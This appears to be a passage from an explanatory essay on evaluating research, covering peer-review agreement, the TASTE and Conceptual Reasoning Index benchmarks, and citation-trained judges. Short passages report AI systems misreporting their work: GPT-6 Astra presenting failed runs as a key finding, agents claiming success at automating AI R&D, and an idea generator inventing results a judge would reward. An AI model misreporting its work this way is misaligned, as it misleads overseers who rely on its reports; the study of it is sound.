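Choosing different reviewers may not improve agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined how agreement was related to factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and the depth of the review, and found that most of the links were small.

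### Do good scores predict good results?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was slightly higher for answers to the question about major impact, at 0.16, and highest for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written.

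They also traced 680 of the rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between quality scores and citations. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

NIH records allow a much larger test. The agency's panels rank each application by percentile, and it mostly funds applications in that order. Among 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, a ranking about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents building on the work. Those figures compare applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions, and projects in the same field and year. The panels had therefore learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' résumés. The relationship was strongest among the best-scored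 grants, where rankings helped predict which projects would produce the most highly cited papers.

An average difference of 15 percent is still a poor guide to any single project. Among grants in the top 20 percentiles, the rankings account for only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.1. If rankings and productivity both followed a bell curve, the better-ranked of two grants would be more productive about 53 percent of the time. *Registered report protocol*, a 2025 plan for research on reviewer agreement, cites a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

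The NIH and NeurIPS results may be closer than they look. The NeurIPS correlation of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so 414 papers are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.1. Both results are consistent with reviewers being slightly able to rank strong work, an ability that is detectable when averaged over thousands of decisions but nearly useless for making a single decision.

To find successful papers that reviewers and editors had missed, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757, as Nature reported. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

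The journals accepted so few papers that even random selection would have missed all 14 about a third of the time, so that record is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it sounds. Across the whole set, papers with worse reviews later received fewer citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also supports the reviewers. It found that manuscripts one journal had rejected later received only about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. Comparing papers within the same journal helps separate the quality of the work from the journal's prestige.

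Citations are also judgments by other researchers, who may cite a paper because it is fashionable or its author is famous. They are useful here because they come later, from many people who have seen the finished work. But they can't show whether everyone missed an important idea.

### Scores for unusual ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether many reviewers share a bias against novelty. They recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school and randomly assigned each 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's identities.

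Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty without asking the evaluators, using the keywords that describe biomedical papers in PubMed, a large database. They counted how many pairs of keywords in each proposal had never appeared together in an earlier paper. A proposal that combined a familiar disease with a method nobody had applied to it would score high on this measure. Evaluators gave higher scores as novelty rose from low to moderate levels, but they marked down the most novel fifth of proposals.

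The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel ones, after controlling for the topic, the applicant's record and the format of the proposal. Without these controls, the difference was only about a quarter of a point and could have been chance. Boudreau and colleagues also could not randomly assign novelty, and they acknowledge that highly novel projects might turn out worse on average. If so, the evaluators were right to be cautious, at least when judging one project at a time.

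Their other main result is firmer, because they did assign evaluators at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. A research funder that assigned specialists to one proposal and outsiders to another would favor the outsiders' proposal, even if the two were equally good.

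### When someone carries out the idea

A reviewer of a proposal has to imagine the results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas at this stage from people and from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote project ideas, and 79 reviewed a mixture of human and model ideas without knowing which were which. They also had all the ideas rewritten in a similar style so that reviewers could not easily recognize the model's prose.

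Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. But they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to separate the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, the other half made the same distinction 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

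In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas would score as well once researchers had carried them out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. New reviewers read the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

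The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment does not change whether somebody had the idea before. Perhaps the first reviewers mistook an unusual description for an unusual idea, or the later reviewers let disappointing results lower all their scores. Either way, reviewers were responding to something besides novelty. The later scores are also opinions, though based on much more evidence, and 43 projects is a small sample. Still, a model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to write proposals that impress people before anyone tries them.

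Reviewers can also miss copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models. They asked the experts to assume that each document might have a source and to look for it, rather than to score the document's novelty. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding the same copying.

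To find the source of a method, an expert needs knowledge of the literature and time to search it, but not the ability to invent the method. The results therefore suggest that some failures to judge novelty come from how people review. A reviewer with a few minutes to give a score out of 10 will often rely on whether an idea feels familiar. Asking the same reviewer to find the closest earlier paper produces evidence that others can check.

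### Does judging take a producer?

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Justin Berg tested whether people who make creative work are better at judging it. He asked 339 circus professionals, some who created acts and others who managed them, to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. The creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than the managers. A laboratory experiment linked this advantage to the creators' practice at coming up with ideas as well as evaluating them.

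Berg's study is some of the best evidence for step 1, because it measured accuracy and found that producing acts helps people judge them. But the creators had no such advantage when they predicted the success of their own acts, so the ability to produce an act cannot be enough to judge it well. The creators' advantage over managers also shrank if their own weak acts had succeeded in the past. A lucky success could mislead even circus performers, who regularly see how audiences react. Most grant reviewers get less feedback than that, because they never find out what happened to the proposals they rejected.

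Researchers also have trouble judging their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed authors alongside the 2021 experiment and found that they typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when NeurIPS accepted about 26 percent. Co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. They had all the knowledge that went into the papers, so their disagreement must have come from something else, such as different views about what makes a contribution valuable.

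Even if doing research helps people judge it, they may be able to learn to judge a field without working in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialty's language and ideas gained by spending a long time with its practitioners. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing their research. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven of the researchers could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

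To pass that test, Collins had to explain established physics convincingly, but he did not have to predict which new detector design would work or which problem would matter in ten years. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about research taste. Collins had also spent years acquiring his knowledge, so interactional expertise is a slow substitute for practice. But Collins and Evans point out that many peer reviewers already rely on it, since they often judge work in narrow specialties they have never contributed to.

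Expertise seems to have little effect on how often grant reviewers agree. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compares pairs of reviewers who have more expertise in an application's subject with pairs who have less. Both kinds of pair agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones. If weak knowledge of the subject were the main cause of disagreement, the more expert pairs should have agreed more often. They may still have been more accurate, but we can't tell that by comparing their scores.

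The evidence on agreement favors the weaker reading of step 1, that evaluation is slow, expensive and noisy. Reviewers recognize weak work with some consistency, and averaging more reviewers makes the scores more reliable. Judges as capable as the producer still disagree, since even co-authors disagree about their own papers. The evidence on accuracy also supports the weaker reading, though less strongly. NIH panels predicted later results slightly better than applicants' records did, and outside experts detected copied methods that they had not invented themselves. Berg's findings on creators suggest that experience of producing improves judgment, but they don't show that every judge must be a producer.

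Averaging evaluators' judgments would not correct a shared distrust of very novel ideas or a shared enthusiasm for ideas that fail in practice. Nearly all the evaluators in these studies were also professionals judging people of roughly their own ability. The stronger reading's most serious prediction is about people judging researchers far better than themselves, which has rarely happened in peer review.

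## How well do AI models judge research?

Peer review is expensive because experts' time is expensive. If language models judged research as well as experts do, step 1 of the argument could be true but hardly matter. Even though judging might take great ability, developers could run as many copies of a capable model as their training needed. So far, models come fairly close to experts at rating written arguments, but most do little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

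### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, the source of proposals A and C, to compare models' research judgment with that of experienced researchers. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for an AI safety fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each to a question that might have prompted it, such as why a model's defenses look strong in tests but fail in use. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of filters cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

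The judges were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for one that a full-time researcher might pitch. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. After scoring alone, the four split into two pairs to discuss and revise their scores. The pairs didn't confer with each other, so one pair's scores could serve as a check on the other's.

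Before discussion, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after talking, the other pair agreed 68 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for strong confidence before talking. Averaging the two partners' original scores produced only 57 percent agreement, so the conversations may have added something beyond averaging.

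That is a better result than Carnes and Pier reported for grant panels, where discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them. But it is based on only about 60 comparisons, so the rise from 59 to 68 percent could easily be chance.

Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They included pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, which gave them 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from the other pair of researchers matched the test's labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. For 50 of the 92 pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83 percent.

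### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues also recorded the conversations and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments or future AI systems would show | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
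| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the cases are misreadings, confusing text or unknown earlier work, which closer reading, clearer writing and a literature search would deal with. Models could plausibly help with all three. Different expectations are harder to resolve, but somebody could test whether, say, a technique works outside the setting where its inventors tried it.

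When researchers give novelty different weights, no experiment would show how much it should count. A model could learn to predict one researcher's choices in such cases, but it would be learning that researcher's priorities.

### Fable 5 and eighteen others

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 models, the newest from July 2026. The models saw the instructions the researchers had followed and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored one proposal above the other. Fable 5 did best, picking the proposal the researcher had scored higher 60 percent of the time. The average across the models was 52 percent, and the lowest was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41 percent.

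| Judge | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question | Same 18 pairs, question hidden | Shift when order flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% | 8 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% | 10 points |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% | 7 points |
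| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% | 12 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% | 24 points |

(For models, the third and fourth columns give results with the motivating question shown. The second column averages over showing and hiding it.)

Someone who flipped a coin for each of 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100. Fable 5's score is at the top of that range, about as high as luck would usually produce. But Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if 19 people flipped coins independently, at least one would do as well as Fable 5 about half the time.

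Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real skill. Its accuracy rose from 48 percent at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60 percent at the highest. It improved similarly, from 46 to 58 percent, when it scored proposals one at a time instead of comparing them. No other model improved in both formats. Random guessing would also be very unlikely to match its 69 percent accuracy on pairs from different questions, though anyone who checks enough subsets will find one where a model does well.

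The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals each appear in ten of the pairs, so a judge that happens to be right about those four scores much higher. On the 52 pairs without them, the researchers agreed with the labels about 70 percent of the time and Fable 5 agreed 62 percent of the time. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is too small to establish with 52 pairs.

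### Order effects and the pull of the question

Many models gave different judgments when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. Reversing the order shifted Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Some of that is ordinary randomness, since asking again in the same order shifted them by 16 points. For Fable 5, both shifts were about 4 points.

Baig and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so that no model would gain or lose by favoring whichever proposal came first. Even so, models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46). A likely reason is that averaging can't create a preference between the proposals if the model has none. If a model gives proposal A a 70 percent chance when A comes first and a 32 percent chance when A comes second, the average is 51 percent, and the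 model chooses A only because that is one point above 50.

The second problem was the motivating question. Judges were instructed to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough, and to assess the research itself. On pairs written for the same question, the researchers agreed with the labels 82 percent of the time, while nearly all the models performed at or below chance. Models explained each choice in about 100 words. For pairs that shared a question, 42 percent of the explanations from five leading models relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 percent for pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, these five models improved by 17 points on average.

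That improvement amounts to about three pairs out of 18 and only brought the models up to roughly chance. Still, several models had chosen the researchers' favorite in fewer than a third of these pairs. A proposal that closely follows the request may be less original. In the argument over A and C, the researcher who preferred C complained that A was "just executing the prompt".

A further experiment supports that explanation. Baig and colleagues asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer. The models' answers about novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with the models' own choices, which followed their answers about importance. Those answers about importance barely matched the researchers' preferences (correlations of 0.07 to 0.23). The models could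 apparently detect a quality that these researchers valued, but gave it little weight. If so, some of their failure comes from how they combine considerations, which may be easier to correct than an inability to tell what is new.

### What 92 pairs can support

Small changes in the instructions changed some scores by as much as the scores differed between models. Opus 5 scored 51 percent when predicting a particular researcher's choice and 62 percent when giving its own opinion. Examples of past scores and comments helped Kimi K3, which reached 66 percent with examples and instructions together, while Opus 5 fell to 41 percent. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a given researcher liked. A higher score achieved this way would not mean better research judgment.

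The 92 labels also come from only six researchers. One supplied 38, and the top two together supplied 65. A model whose priorities differed from those two researchers' would score badly even if most of the field agreed with it.

Filtering makes the test more reliable but also easier than real decisions, because a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points in every remaining pair. Research leaders also face close calls. On the unfiltered comparisons, experts agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, and no model could do much better than that at predicting a second expert's preference. A test of close calls would therefore need some standard other than expert opinion.

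A reader of Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Being unable to search seriously limits a model's ability to judge novelty. The result applies to quick judgments based only on the text.

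Larger collections of proposals exist, but their labels are not necessarily better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores. With that many proposals, luck has much less effect on comparisons between models. But the labels also reflect disagreements among the reviewers, who were judging finished papers with results. Other researchers use citations instead of reviewers' scores, and untrained models did poorly by that standard too in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*.

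### Rating an argument instead of a project

Models do better at judging arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study what they call conceptual questions, such as whether an ethical theory is correct. These questions have no answer to look up and no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by debating. Their central idea is that an argument is easier to judge than the conclusion it supports. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good, may still agree that a particular objection to it is strong.

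Experts rated critiques of short texts that defend positions on topics including ethics, AI safety and decision theory. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The most important are centrality (whether the critique attacks something the position depends on), strength (whether the attack succeeds), correctness and an overall score. A rating took about 5 to 15 minutes for short texts.

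One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 missed this mistake and gave the critique 0.9.

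Cooper and colleagues tested whether such ratings are more than personal opinion by having four to six experts independently rate 52 critiques and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They told the experts to change a rating only because of a specific consideration, not just because others disagreed. Most of the early disagreements came from reading a text differently, and only three large ones remained after the discussion. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

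In September 2025 the best model was some way behind the experts. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, his scores differed from her first ratings by a weighted average of 0.14, and GPT-5's differed by 0.21. By August 2026, the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques and was the main part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Most of them work at Redwood Research, and they built the index with Anthropic. It combines three tests:

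- Rating critiques counts for 60 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the scores, explains that they are the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.
- Consistency counts for 20 percent. A model that thinks A has a 30 percent chance of being true should not give "A and B" a 40 percent chance. The index uses 567 such constraints, all checked by hand.
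- Decision theory counts for 20 percent, with 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself. Fable 5 answered 98 percent correctly.

Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and loosely expected the best models to start reaching the ceiling on rating critiques about a year later.

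Some of this success may come from recognizing style. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warned that a model could do well just by recognizing which kind it was reading. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a high score partly measures agreement with her.

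The contrast with TASTE still makes sense, because a critique contains most of what an expert needs to judge it, whereas the value of a proposal depends on experiments nobody has run. Cheap judges of arguments could therefore help with part of research evaluation by finding the weak step in a proposal's reasoning. Somebody would still have to weigh those findings to decide which project to fund, and one of the main reasons the TASTE researchers disagreed was that they weighed such considerations differently.

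### Models judging their own work

Researchers spend more time judging their own unfinished work than judging other people's proposals. They have to notice when a result is an artifact, when a first draft is not good enough and which finding to lead with. Epoch AI tests this judgment indirectly by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

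*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have counted the empty answers, but recognizing that they were evidence about the setup required judgment. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

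Newer models had similar problems in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff decided which work was better and may favor their house style, but that would not explain why the models struggled to pick out key findings.

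Researchers call a judge's tendency to favor its own output self-preference. It isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's answer may be the best one available. To detect bias, researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as Epoch's grading by hand. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

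Developers can avoid the simplest form of self-preference by using one company's model to judge another's. That works less well if the model being judged was trained on the judge's output, because the judge may favor writing that resembles its own. TASTE can't detect self-preference, since Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

AI models' poor judgment of their own work also matters when the work has a measurable result. Owen and Bye (2026) answered the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They asked AI agents to invent a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing.

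### Are good producers good judges?

Practice at creating acts helped Berg's circus performers judge other people's acts. If models are similar, their judgment should improve as they get better at everything else, and developers would get capable evaluators without training models specifically to evaluate.

Cooper and colleagues tested how well 2025 models judge arguments by measuring how often they ranked critiques in the wrong order, with bigger mistakes counting for more. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that developers mainly train this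 kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. Leike's team had suspected something similar about fuzzy tasks.

On proposals, the link between general capability and judgment is hard to see. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, only four points below GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the best scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so four points is about three and a half months of progress. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 percent on TASTE, below Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but did no better than chance on TASTE when predicting researchers' choices. Each TASTE score is uncertain by about ten points, so a moderate link could easily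 go unnoticed, though a strong one probably would not.

The general index is not a reliable guide to research work either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on it, but in Hong's study Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent.

TASTE also includes one model, Opus 4.6, that both wrote and judged proposals. The researchers gave some of its proposals scores of 4 or 5, comparable to good human work. But when it had to pick the better of two of its own proposals, it agreed with the researchers only 45 percent of the time. A model that writes 80 proposals for each question can produce some good ones without being able to identify them. A person with research taste can do both, so this result suggests that producing an occasional good idea and recognizing it are separate abilities, at least in a model that can make thousands of attempts.

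Baig and colleagues had run into the same difficulty earlier, in December 2025, when they used a model to write 40 proposals and entered the two they thought best in a real selection round without telling the judges where they came from. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, although three people who knew the field had picked it from the 40. Nobody noticed that a model had written them.

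## Can later results replace judges of research?

The judges who ranked a model-written proposal last may have been wrong about it, and so may the three people who picked it out of 40. Only carrying out the project would show what it finds. If developers could carry out proposed projects in general and reward a model for the results, step 3 would fail, because training would not have to depend on anyone's preferences.

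Researchers have tried replacing judges with citations, experimental results, and the amount of computing a researcher uses to reach a given score. These outcomes can train and test some parts of research taste, but they work best after somebody has chosen the problem.

### Learning from citations

Citations are plentiful and easy to collect. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train both a judge and a producer of research ideas. They took 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 fewer citations than the other and at least 30 percent fewer. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

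The training has two stages:

1. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them and picks the one it expects to have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The producer reads the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge then runs a tournament in which each idea meets every other, 28 comparisons in all. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

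An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the eight ideas are all excellent or all poor. The judge therefore only has to rank ideas, which Tong and colleagues consider easier and more reliable than scoring each one.

A judge's answer counted as correct only if it picked the right paper regardless of which of the two was shown first. The best judge trained for the task, built from the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B, was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task, was right on 81.6 percent, a difference of only 11 pairs. The training also helped on later papers and on measures other than citations.

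| Test of the 30B judge | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Some of the 2025 papers came out after Qwen3-30B did, so it could not have seen them in training. It still improved from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on pairs of those papers. It also improved when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, so it was not just recognizing work from famous laboratories.

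However, the test pairs are easier than most real choices. In the main test, the losing paper had at least 32 fewer citations than the winner and at most half as many. The ICLR pairs set papers from the top tenth of each year's scores against papers from the bottom tenth. NIH panels order two strong grants correctly only about 53 percent of the time, but those grants had no such gaps between them, so these figures do not show that the judge is better than a panel.

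Some of the improvement also comes from learning to give the same answer when the order of the papers is swapped. A model that guessed at random would be right in both orders 25 percent of the time, and one that always chose the paper shown first would score zero. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent afterwards. Its first score was far below 25 percent, so it must have been choosing mostly by position.

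The results for the producer are harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues trained a 30B producer with a 4B judge that had learned from citations, then asked three other language models to compare its ideas with those of the untrained producer. The trained producer won 81.5 percent of the time. When they repeated the training with a 4B judge that had never learned from citations, the producer still won 73.0 percent of the time. Equally good producers would each win half the time, so training with the second judge achieved 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. For papers from later in 2025, the win rates were 83.0 and 70.5 percent. Learning from citations helped, but most of the gain came from training with an ordinary model as the judge.

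Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three models, like the training judge, predicted which idea would collect more citations. Their majority vote was correct for 84.4 percent of real papers, but the abstracts of real papers describe work that somebody did. The producer writes abstracts for papers that do not exist, and it may invent the results. In one example, the untrained producer proposed a way to make a model's attempts more varied before reinforcement learning, and wrote that the method had worked on logic and programming tasks. A judge that has learned to rely on such claims in real abstracts would reward a producer for making them up.

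### Fashion and late recognition

Tong and colleagues treat citations as the verdict of a research community, drawing on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Using citations this way replaces the preferences of a few evaluators with those of a whole field, including any biases that the field shares.

Citations depend partly on fashion, because a paper on a crowded topic has more potential readers who might cite it, whether or not it teaches them much. The judge that had learned from citations also became better at predicting attention in the news and on social media, which suggests that it had partly learned what people notice. Good papers may attract both kinds of attention, so the result doesn't prove this. But the producer's training also favors popular topics, because it starts from highly cited papers and never requires the producer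 to look for a neglected problem. If many researchers took their ideas from such a producer, they would also crowd into the topics the judge favored, and the extra citations would seem to confirm the judge's predictions.

Another problem is that some work is recognized late. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, but they have to train on the citations it has now. Papers from the 1990s have had decades to collect citations, while the 2025 test papers had between 7 and 19 months before the count stopped on July 22, 2026. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A judge trained on citations in 1890 would have rated work like his poorly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest modeling how citations grow over time, which would help only if neglected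 papers that later succeed have something recognizable in common.

Citations also provide little evidence of what would have happened without a paper, and the paper's importance depends on that. Only finished, public work has a citation count, so the judge never learns about projects that researchers considered and dropped.

### Predicting which method will win

An experiment can show that a popular method does not work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict such results from descriptions alone. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and the model must predict which will do better on a set of at least three benchmarks. They took the methods and results from published papers, and students checked the test questions against those papers.

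Their system searches for related earlier papers, summarizes them and gives the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs of methods. The system predicted the winner for 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair had at least one method that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 52 percent. Here too, an answer counted as wrong if it changed with the order of the two methods, so some of GPT-4.1's errors without the extra training may have been inconsistent answers.

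Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 experts in natural language processing to answer 45 of the harder questions. Five experts who knew the topic answered each question, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 questions (48.9 percent), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores gives 27 correct answers (60 percent). With so few questions, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. The comparison is fairly good evidence that experts find the task very hard, but weaker evidence that the system is better at it.

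The experts' individual answers matched the majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, so even five people flipping coins would each match it about 69 percent of the time. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

Published papers may also contain hints about which method won. Authors usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a judge could do well by picking whichever looks newer. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Its accuracy also stayed about the same when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods. It was somewhat more accurate when the winner had the longer description.

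Wen and colleagues tried to avoid the bias of published work altogether by testing their system on projects that had not yet appeared anywhere. They used 33 comparisons from experiments that Si, Hashimoto and Yang had commissioned on ideas from people and a language model. The system was right on 21, or 63.6 percent, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each comparison set a new idea against an existing baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, a judge could score well by always choosing the baseline.

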